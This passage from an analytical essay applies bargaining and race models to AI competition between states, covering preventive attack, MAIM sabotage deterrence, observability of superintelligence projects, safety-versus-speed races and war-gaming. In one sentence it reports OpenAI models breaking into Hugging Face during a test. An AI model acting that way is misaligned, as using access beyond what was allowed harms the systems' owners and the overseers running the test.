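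Neither certainty can last, so on these numbers the only stable outcome is for the owner to buy the software 60 per cent of the time and for the rival to make the low offer one time in six. War follows when the rival makes the low offer to an owner that has the software, which happens 10 per cent of the time. The percentages measure how unsure each side must be before neither can gain by changing its behaviour, so the result can apply even if governments don't choose at random. Meirowitz and Sartori think it explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

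In this example the rival waits until the software is ready. It might prefer to attack earlier.

### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) model that choice as a game between a target, which may arm in secret, and a rival, which may attack to stop it. The two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods.

1. The target decides whether to arm, at a cost of *k*. The new capability will be ready only in the second period.
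2. If the target is arming, the rival detects it with probability *p*. If the target is not arming, the rival finds nothing.
3. The rival either attacks, which stops any arming, or offers the target a share of the prize.
4. The target accepts the offer or fights.
5. If there has been no attack, the rival makes a new offer in the second period. It has to offer more if the target has armed.

*E*, the discounted gain from arming, is the increase in what the target could expect from a war in the second period, valued from the first. The rival would have to concede this amount, so it is also the rival's loss. The cost of preventive war, *c*, is the share of the first period's prize that fighting destroys. The rival bears all of this cost because in peace it would have offered the target only what the target could get by fighting and kept the rest.

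Peace prevails if any one of three conditions holds:

- *E* ≤ *k*. The gain from arming does not cover its cost, so the target does not arm.
- *E* ≤ *c*. An attack would cost the rival more than it saved. The target can arm, and the rival puts up with it.
- (1 − *p*)*E* ≤ *k*. The rival is so likely to detect arming, and to attack when it does, that the target does not try.

If all three fail, the two sides are back in the situation that Meirowitz and Sartori describe. A target that always armed would always face an attack, so arming would be pointless. If it never armed, the rival would never attack, and arming in secret would pay. The target therefore arms with probability

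*q* = 1 / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*E*/*c*].

The rival always attacks when it detects arming. When it finds nothing, it attacks with probability

*a* = 1 − *k* / [(1 − *p*)*E*].

The overall probability of attack is

*A* = 1 − *k* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*E*],

and the share of attacks that hit a target that was not arming is (1 − *q*)*a*/*A*.

The formula for *q* comes from the rival's position after it has searched and found nothing. If the rival attacks, it loses *c* for certain and avoids a loss of *E* only if the target is arming. It is therefore indifferent between attacking and not attacking when it believes the chance that the target is arming is exactly *c*/*E*. The target arms just often enough to keep the rival's estimate at that level.

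### An illustrative example

With illustrative values of *E* = 0.4, *c* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the target arms in 200 of 300 cases. The rival detects 100 of these and attacks every time. In the other 200 cases it finds nothing. The target is arming in half of them, but the rival cannot tell which, and it attacks half the time whether or not the target is arming. In total it attacks in 200 cases, or two-thirds, and 50 of those attacks, a quarter, hit a target that was not arming.

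The table repeats the calculation for other chances of detection.

| Chance of detection (*p*) | Target arms | Rival attacks after finding nothing | Rival attacks overall | Attacks on a target that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 67% | 71% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

Better detection steadily reduces the share of attacks that are mistaken, but it hardly changes how often the rival attacks until *p* reaches 0.75. The chance of an attack is still 62 per cent when *p* is 0.7. At 0.75 it falls to zero because the third condition now holds, as (1 − 0.75) × 0.4 equals the cost of arming, 0.1. The target is then indifferent between arming and not arming, and Debs and Monteiro assume that it doesn't arm.

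Below that point, better detection even makes the target arm more often. A rival that searches well and finds nothing is more reassured, so a target that has escaped notice is more likely to finish arming.

These percentages are not forecasts. States often improve their weapons in secret, and their rivals almost never attack them for it. This is consistent with the model, because most improvements are small compared with the losses from a war, so the second condition holds. The model applies to rare cases in which a government fears a large shift in power and thinks it can prevent the shift without heavy losses.

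### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. In the model, the attack was mistaken but not necessarily irrational. Washington could not rule out a secret programme, thought that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be a serious danger, and expected to win quickly. The smaller the losses a government expects from a war, the less evidence it needs to attack. In the example above, halving *c* from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the suspicion needed to justify an attack from 50 to 25 per cent.

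The inspections pose a problem for this reading. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If American officials had started out two-thirds sure that Iraq was arming, and the inspectors would have found a real programme nine times out of ten, this report should have left the officials only 17 per cent sure. Under the example's numbers, they should then have waited. Defenders of the rational reading can answer that the officials put *p*, the chance that inspectors would find a real programme, much lower. Vice President Dick Cheney had warned in August 2002 that the inspectors' return would provide "false comfort".

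Another objection is that the United States may have wanted the war for reasons other than weapons. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998. If some officials valued his removal for its own sake, the weapons were partly a justification, and no feasible amount of detection would have satisfied those officials.

The model also assumes that both governments know what a war would cost, but Washington badly underestimated the cost of the Iraq war. David Lake, a political scientist who examined that war using bargaining theory, concluded that the theory takes too little account of biased judgement on both sides. The model leaves out third parties too, because the target has only one audience, its potential attacker. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogator that he had worried about looking weak to Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about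 his weapons.

The model explains why a failure to find weapons could not settle the matter in Washington, but it explains much less well why the war happened.

### What AI changes

AI affects several quantities in the model. Software leaves fewer traces than a missile base, so the chance of detection, *p*, is probably lower. The cost of arming, *k*, may be lower too, because a company may already have built most of what the armed forces need while serving civilian customers. In the example, cutting *k* from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the chance of an attack from 67 to 93 per cent and the chance of detection needed to keep the peace from 75 to 95 per cent.

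But an attack on software may also achieve less. With the drone fleets, the software adds 30 points to the owner's chance of victory next year, which is worth 0.27 today at a discount factor of 0.9, while war destroys 0.2. So even a rival that knew for certain about the software would have to remove about three-quarters of the owner's advantage to make an attack worthwhile. Bombing the laboratory would not do that if the engineers had kept copies of the code elsewhere. The rival could destroy the drones themselves, but the owner could install the same code on new ones.

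In a longer version of Debs and Monteiro's model, the game continues indefinitely and an attack prevents the target from arming for a limited number of periods. Suppose a target that had armed would reduce its rival's payoff by 0.04 every year, attacking would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.2 once, and detection is too weak to deter arming. With the same discount factor, an attack is worthwhile only if it prevents arming for at least seven years. If it would prevent arming for less time, the rival does not attack and the target arms. An attack on code alone seems very unlikely to prevent arming for seven years, because competing developers often repeat one another's advances within months.

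The largest AI models are easier to attack while they are being trained, because training requires a great deal of hardware in known places and the owner cannot quickly replace a destroyed data centre. Once training ends, the model is a file that can be copied to several countries within an hour. A rival that wants to stop such a project therefore has good reason to act before training ends, even though that is when it knows least about what the model will be able to do.

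How much it would gain depends on *E*, which is disputed. Much of the recent debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner safely attack a state with well-protected nuclear forces. He says a disarming first strike would be too complex and impossible to rehearse, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements or other ways of delivering bombs. If he is right, even a large AI lead would give its owner limited power to coerce another nuclear state, and much of the reason for a preventive attack would disappear.

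Political scientist Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, regardless of what it can do. This makes it hard to decide how much to tell governments about AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether it is better to inform policymakers fully about powerful AI or mostly avoid the subject, since leaders who expect it to transform the world may be more willing to fight over it. He notes that informing them seems the obvious answer but is not certain to be right.

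*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A possible reason, based on the study's model, is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect it to reduce its losses from attacking. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the same work, adds that uncertainty about AGI could make preventive pressure especially strong, or make leaders reluctant to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

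A rival can also respond to a lead by catching up. Mueller thinks China might be content to follow quickly behind American developers and learn from them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A state that expects to copy an advance within a year loses less if its rival gets it first.

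### Threatening sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance

Some strategists want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could threaten every other state's survival. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to be the first to build it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

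Under MAIM, states watch one another's AI projects. If one makes a bid for dominance, the others first try covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that fails, they move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should make the bid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that some version of this standoff may arise by default, and that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

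MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation. But MAIM threatens an attack before a project succeeds, rather than retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because the developer loses its project either way.

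Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the policy. He had also objected, with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller, that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state. A government that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well try.

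Debs and Monteiro's model shows when that objection succeeds. Their target also loses only its investment when the rival attacks, and it is still deterred if the probability of detection, *p*, is at least 1 − *k*/*E*, where *k* is the cost of arming and *E* is the gain. If arming costs 0.1 and the gain is 0.4, the rival needs to detect it 75 per cent of the time. For a bid for near-total dominance, with a gain of 0.9, this rises to 89 per cent. If commercial developers have already paid for most of the work and the extra cost is only 0.01, it rises to 99 per cent. If the rival could also inflict a loss of 0.9 on a state it caught, detecting half of all attempts would be enough, but the rival would have to threaten a major war, and the other state might not believe the threat.

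Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Early sabotage would show that its rivals are serious, and threats against especially dangerous methods could steer it towards safer ones. The state would also have to divert money from research to protection. They argue, too, that a state which hardens its project and refuses to negotiate reveals its intentions. That inference is doubtful, because a state that fears an unprovoked attack has the same reason to protect itself.

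Covert sabotage costs the attacker much less than war, which makes the threat more believable but mistaken attacks more common. With the example's original numbers and a 50 per cent chance of detection, lowering the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the probability of attack from 67 to 56 per cent, because the target arms less often. But the share of attacks that hit a target that was not arming rises from 25 to 70 per cent. Mistakenly sabotaging a training run is a far smaller error than mistakenly invading a country, provided that the victim doesn't retaliate.

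### Knowing how close a rival is

MAIM requires states to judge whether a rival is pursuing superintelligence, which is hard to do from outside. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new kind of model and learn of the danger too late.

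Arnold thinks that supporters of MAIM rely too much on chips, computing power and data centres, which are the easiest things to watch. New algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Watching more signs would help, but developers are spread over many laboratories and sites, and a state that wants to avoid sabotage has a reason to spread false information about its progress.

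Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out false alarms. A rival in their game never sees evidence of arming that isn't happening, but with AI such evidence could be common. Suppose there are 100 large AI projects, ten of which are bids for dominance. If monitors correctly flag eight of the ten but also flag 18 of the other 90, only 31 per cent of the flagged projects are real threats. Suppose also that a rival would lose 0.2 by attacking. If it fears losing 0.4 to a real threat, it should hold back, because it needs to be at least 50 per cent sure. If it fears losing 0.9, it needs to be only 22 per cent sure, so it would attack a flagged project knowing that the project was probably not a threat. The model's most worrying implication for superintelligence is that the more a government fears the outcome, the weaker the evidence on which it can rationally attack.

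In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence at all. A state has to tell its rival clearly what not to do, which is hard when neither can describe the future system or name reliable signs that it is close. Deterrence also depends on the assumptions that there is a clear line between having the capability and not having it, and that an army could use a new model as soon as it existed. If states expect superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, perhaps no threat would be enough to stop them. Lonergan finds it more plausible to deter particular uses of military AI, but she accepts that credible threats to power supplies, data centres and chips could still influence a government's decisions.

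Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to similar criticism two months earlier. The line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human direction. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat. States could begin with a vague threat and clarify it through talks, inspections and, if necessary, small acts of sabotage.

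The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it seems. When a power grid fails, everyone can see that something has happened, even if the threshold for retaliation is unclear. In a recursion, AI systems would direct the research inside a data centre, which would look much the same from outside as if people were directing it. The proposed line can be written down clearly, but a foreign government would need a spy or an inspector to know when a developer had crossed it.

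Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put a recursion at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic of their argument, says that it could finish in days or weeks, before any rival could respond. OpenAI's internal model of August 2026 shows how quickly a state might have to act, although it was not a superintelligence. It had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics within 11 days of the start of its training. A government that took two weeks to analyse its satellite images would have learned of the model from OpenAI's announcement.

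Other critics question whether there will be a single moment of danger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to produce usable weapons. A state watching this happen would have no obvious time to attack. Mazarr also reports that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think a decisive moment is near. If that is right, the present risk is low, though it could rise quickly if either government changed its mind.

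Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many criticisms of MAIM are about the race for superintelligence itself. They say poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that their plan at least adds talks, inspections and limited first steps. They are right that the temptation would exist anyway, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage and built the forces to carry it out may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

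### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr argues that neither superpower could destroy the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI highly vulnerable, since developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and most have poor security. Both claims can be true, because an attacker might need to hit only a few sites to ruin one training run, but hundreds to stop the other side from trying again the following year. In Debs and Monteiro's longer model, whether an attack is worthwhile depends largely on how long it is expected to delay the other side.

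In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest new AI sites to become high-value targets. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Its strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence of whether a government would start a war over one. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might try to block a Chinese AGI project, but warns that nobody may be able to observe the moment AGI emerges.

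Mazarr would reduce the temptation by making attacks ineffective. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes.

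Supporters of MAIM see the same measures as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

The model helps to distinguish two kinds of concealment. A state can hide where its computers are without hiding what it is doing with them. This makes an attack less effective without making the project harder to detect, so it should calm the rival. Hiding the project itself lowers *p* and should alarm the rival, which may attack on suspicion. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because inspectors who confirm what a data centre is doing usually learn where it is.

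A state that begins to disperse its data centres gives its rival a reason to attack before the work is finished. Dispersal would be least provocative if both sides did it early, when neither thought the other was close to a breakthrough.

### Fear of being attacked first

All these arguments concern preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it fears being weaker later. A different danger arises when each side fears that the other is about to strike. In 1960 Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and illustrated it with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

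A small initial doubt about a rival's intentions can be enough to make a government attack. Suppose each of two governments knows its own intentions but not the other's. Ten per cent of the governments it might be facing would attack whatever happened. Another 20 per cent would attack only if they saw at least a 10 per cent chance of being attacked themselves, another 20 per cent would need a 30 per cent chance, and the remaining half would need a 50 per cent chance. The first group creates a 10 per cent chance of attack, which is enough for the second group to attack too. That raises the chance to 30 per cent, which brings in the third group, and then to 50 per cent, which brings in everyone else. If only 5 per cent of governments would attack whatever happened, the second group would not attack and the process would never start.

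Neither side in this example is arming, and all either could gain from a war is avoiding a worse one. Knowing exactly what weapons the other side had would not reassure them. They would need confidence that they could survive a first strike and respond, because a state that can do this has no reason to attack first on a rumour. Protected submarines can provide that confidence, but they do little to reduce preventive motives, since a state may be safe now and still fear its rival's position in five years.

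To stop the autonomous fleet, a preventive attacker would strike the software laboratory or the factory a year before the drones were ready. A government driven by reciprocal fear would instead strike the finished drones on their airfields during a crisis, perhaps within hours. Fast autonomous weapons could increase the danger of this kind of crisis attack if they gave an advantage to whoever launched first.

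The two dangers can merge in a race for superintelligence. Arnold describes a government that decides to attack first because it expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks the government is close to building superintelligence. The government is acting out of fear of the preventive attack its own project might provoke, not to stop the rival's project. A threat of sabotage meant to discourage such projects would give it more reason to be afraid.

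Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, considers a carefully planned nuclear first strike unlikely even if AGI improved its chances. He is more concerned about reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or the early stages of a war. He also thinks AI could reduce the danger. If both sides could penetrate each other's military computers, neither could be sure that its own systems would work when it gave the order, and starting any complicated operation would become riskier. This effect, which he calls a "mild force for peace", depends on the two sides having roughly equal cyber abilities and both knowing it.

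## How uncertainty about the lead changes a race

In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness makes an attack less likely, because a state that would certainly notice its rival secretly arming has no need to attack on suspicion. But knowing a rival's strength can also make a race more dangerous, because a state that finds its rival close behind may rush a new technology into use before it is safe.

### Trading safety for speed

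Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to be first with a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a new biological weapon. The model contains no war. The danger is an accident that harms everyone, like the escape of anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but potentially much worse. It uses these quantities:

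- *x*, capability: a state's strength in research, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s*, safety: the effort a state puts into avoiding an accident, from 0 to 1. If the state wins the race, *s* is also the chance that it can use the technology without a disaster.
- *k*, performance in the race, which equals *x* − *s*. Every unit of safety costs a unit of performance.
- *η*, enmity: how much worse it is for a state if its rival wins safely than if it wins safely itself. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe victory for the rival 1 − *η*, and a disaster 0.
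- *m*, decisiveness: how reliably the state with the better performance wins.

The first state's chance of winning is exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)], where exp is the exponential function. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows both states' capabilities, only its own, or neither. When both capabilities are known, the race is easiest to follow if *m* grows without limit, so that the better performer always wins. A leader ahead in capability by Δ then chooses a safety level of Δ/*η*, capped at 1. With *η* at 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, and therefore a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5.

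The leader can't choose more safety than this because its rival would overtake it. Suppose the leader chooses 0.5. If the leader wins, the rival has an even chance of an outcome worth 0.1, so it expects 0.05 from losing. The rival would be willing to cut its own safety almost to 0.05 to win, which would give it an advantage of 0.45. The leader needs a capability lead of 0.45 to cancel that advantage. A leader with a smaller lead has to choose less safety.

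If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot adjust to how close the race is. In the same limit, with all capabilities between 0 and *μ* equally likely, a state with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*), up to a maximum of 1. A state with a capability of 0.95 then chooses 0.5 whoever it faces. The table compares the two conditions for that state.

| Rival's capability | Lead | Leader's safety if both know | Leader's safety if each knows only its own |
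|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Openness removes the danger when the rival is far behind, but raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent when the rival is close. Secrecy is most dangerous when both states are weak, because each suspects it is behind and gambles to catch up.

### How decisive the race has to be

Whether openness makes races safer on average, across all possible pairs of states, depends on *m*. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, openness is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. When *m* is 6, luck still matters a good deal in a close race. But two states picked at random differ in capability by 0.48 on average, and with that gap, the stronger would win 95 per cent of the time if both took equal care.

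As luck plays a larger part in an open race, states quickly become less willing to cut corners, because two evenly matched states gain little by doing so when chance may decide the result anyway. In a secret race, each state expects a sizeable gap between itself and its rival, so a small increase in the role of luck changes its choice less.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had studied the same question in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They assumed that the best performer always wins and found that openness makes disaster more likely between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends on small leads being decisive. Even then, openness need not do much harm. For the values they plot, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of about 49 per cent with or without openness when *m*, the decisiveness of a lead, is unlimited. Openness therefore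 does the most harm when decisiveness is high but finite.

States that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own, and are often in much less. In the same limiting case, their chance of disaster is 20 per cent. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether skimping on safety would win the race or lose a victory it would have had anyway.

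These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, and the 20 per cent figure rises to 56 per cent. AI may be closer to this second case, because a developer can have an accident before it wins, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

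Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to rise as a technology matures, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. Some Manhattan Project physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the project later went ahead with the first test.

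The example fits, but the United States had also entered the Second World War in the meantime, which is a simpler explanation for the secrecy and haste. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. His regret supports the idea that uncertainty about a rival drives a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose.

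Unlike real states, the two states in the model cannot spy, bluff, share results or drop out, and both know how decisive the race is (*m*). A government deciding today whether to reveal an AI system would have to guess both *m* and its rival's capability, and one guess could favor revealing the system while the other favored concealing it.

### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical example of secrecy making a race worse is the "missile gap". In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Within weeks it launched the first two satellites. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the controversy to an intelligence estimate written soon afterwards, which described the Soviet test programme as possibly already on a "crash" basis. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were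 making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959.

Declassified documents show how wrong American estimates of Soviet missile strength were. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 50 to 100. A memo from early September in the State Department archive reports that individual estimates ran from "a few" to 125, and that the official range was probably too high. Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department has since published, cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Air Force intelligence dissented, holding that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies expected 75 to 125 by then. A later estimate in the State Department records put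 the number at 105 to 120 on 1 October 1963.

Soviet bluffing was only one cause of the error. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, also lists effective Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests. The highest estimate in September 1961 came from the US Air Force, which would operate America's own long-range missiles. Spy planes and Corona satellites eventually corrected the error by photographing launch sites. A government that overestimated a rival's military software could not count on photographs to correct its mistake.

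Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States raced because it believed it was behind. They count 40 American missiles and four Soviet ones in 1961, and more than 1,000 American missiles by 1965. Their Soviet figure is lower than the official September estimate of 10 to 25 launchers, though that estimate included the possibility that the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few of them.

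The dates are a problem for their argument, because on their own figures about 96 per cent of the build-up came after Washington had learned that it was ahead. Uncertainty may still have started the build-up, even though better information did not stop it. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and such programmes take years to produce weapons. They also say that the corrected estimate gave officials a basis for rationalising defence purchases in 1962 and 1963. The build-up might have been larger without that estimate.

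Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the United States might not have raced if Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts with evidence. But those leaders had very few missiles, so an honest display in 1959 would have revealed Soviet weakness and ended the bluff Khrushchev was relying on. Washington would probably have found it reassuring, but Moscow had good reason to refuse. The later correction of US estimates exposed the bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak.

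According to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, from March 1963, the Soviets were not trying to match American numbers after the gap was exposed, but they were also unwilling to accept inferiority. The agencies expected them to compensate in other ways, such as missile defences, protected silos and submarines. Knowing that it was far behind therefore changed how the Soviet Union competed, but did not persuade it to stop.

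The case is also an imperfect test of the model because it was largely a contest over the number of missiles, not a race to invent something first. The model predicts that the United States would take less care over safety, but neither the size of the arsenals nor the speed of the build-up shows that it did.

### Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example of openness intensifying a close race. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after Sputnik's launch in October 1957. An American attempt failed that December, and another succeeded at the end of January 1958. The United States turned out to be only four months behind, but Americans could not have known that in October, so their reaction may have come more from shock and lost prestige than from an accurate view of the gap. The type of rocket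 that launched Sputnik had also flown in the August missile test, so it is hard to treat the satellite race as open and the missile race as secret.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as an example of secrecy preventing a race. The country assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, had six by 1990 and then dismantled them. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but did not know how far the programme had gone, and no rival began a bomb programme in response. Secrecy may have helped, but it is unclear who would have raced, since the superpowers already had huge arsenals and South Africa's neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb whatever they knew. The researchers picked one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, so the cases illustrate their model but do not test it.

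### Playing out an AI race

No state has yet finished an AI race like the one in the model, so some researchers have simulated one. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to twelve players. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. The teams race towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

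Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects before it knows what the others are doing. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

Hidden information affected play throughout. Teams often stole AI models or research secrets, and victims could discover near the end of the game that they had lost a lead they thought was safe. Players also secretly broke public promises, for example by continuing research they had signed a treaty to limit. They often defected from the few agreements they made to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In "quite a few" games, the side behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

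Military forces in the game seemed less destabilising than cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because teams must build armies in public but can often develop cyber power in secret. They also suspect players see a cyberattack as a smaller breach of international norms, which would explain the difference equally well.

Facilitators gave the winning team a chance to delay its system for safety reasons in almost every game, and no team took it. This agrees with the prediction that close races reduce caution. The players had some knowledge of the danger, since at least 39 of the games included people who had some expertise in AI development or governance, or were training for such work. Cooperation sometimes worked, and games tended to end better when players coordinated early, built trust over several turns, or agreed to pause before the most advanced systems were within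 reach.

Such games can suggest how one event might lead to another. For example, a planner might not have considered what happens when a state discovers a theft too late to negotiate. But the games cannot show how likely any such sequence is. Suppose the trailing side had attacked in a quarter of the games. A different rule for resolving attacks might have halved that figure, and nobody knows which rule is more realistic. Players also face none of the risk to their country that real leaders would face in starting a war.

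Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the way they ran and studied the game adds further bias. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote up the lessons. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, who may have misjudged how Chinese leaders would behave. The designers deliberately made AI progress fast in the game, although they say real progress then turned out closer to it than they had expected.

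### Is there an AI arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which rivals of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending normally grew about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but during arms races it grew more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25. The United States and China might qualify as rivals, but Scharre does not think the spending meets the definition. One estimate put American spending on military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

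That estimate is now six years old, and AI has so many uses that spending on it is hard to separate from the rest of a military budget. More recent evidence shows growth, but not clearly at the rate Wallace required. Kempkey and colleagues find that several states are spending more on autonomous systems. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies were worth up to $800 million in total, about 0.1 per cent of its 2020 budget.

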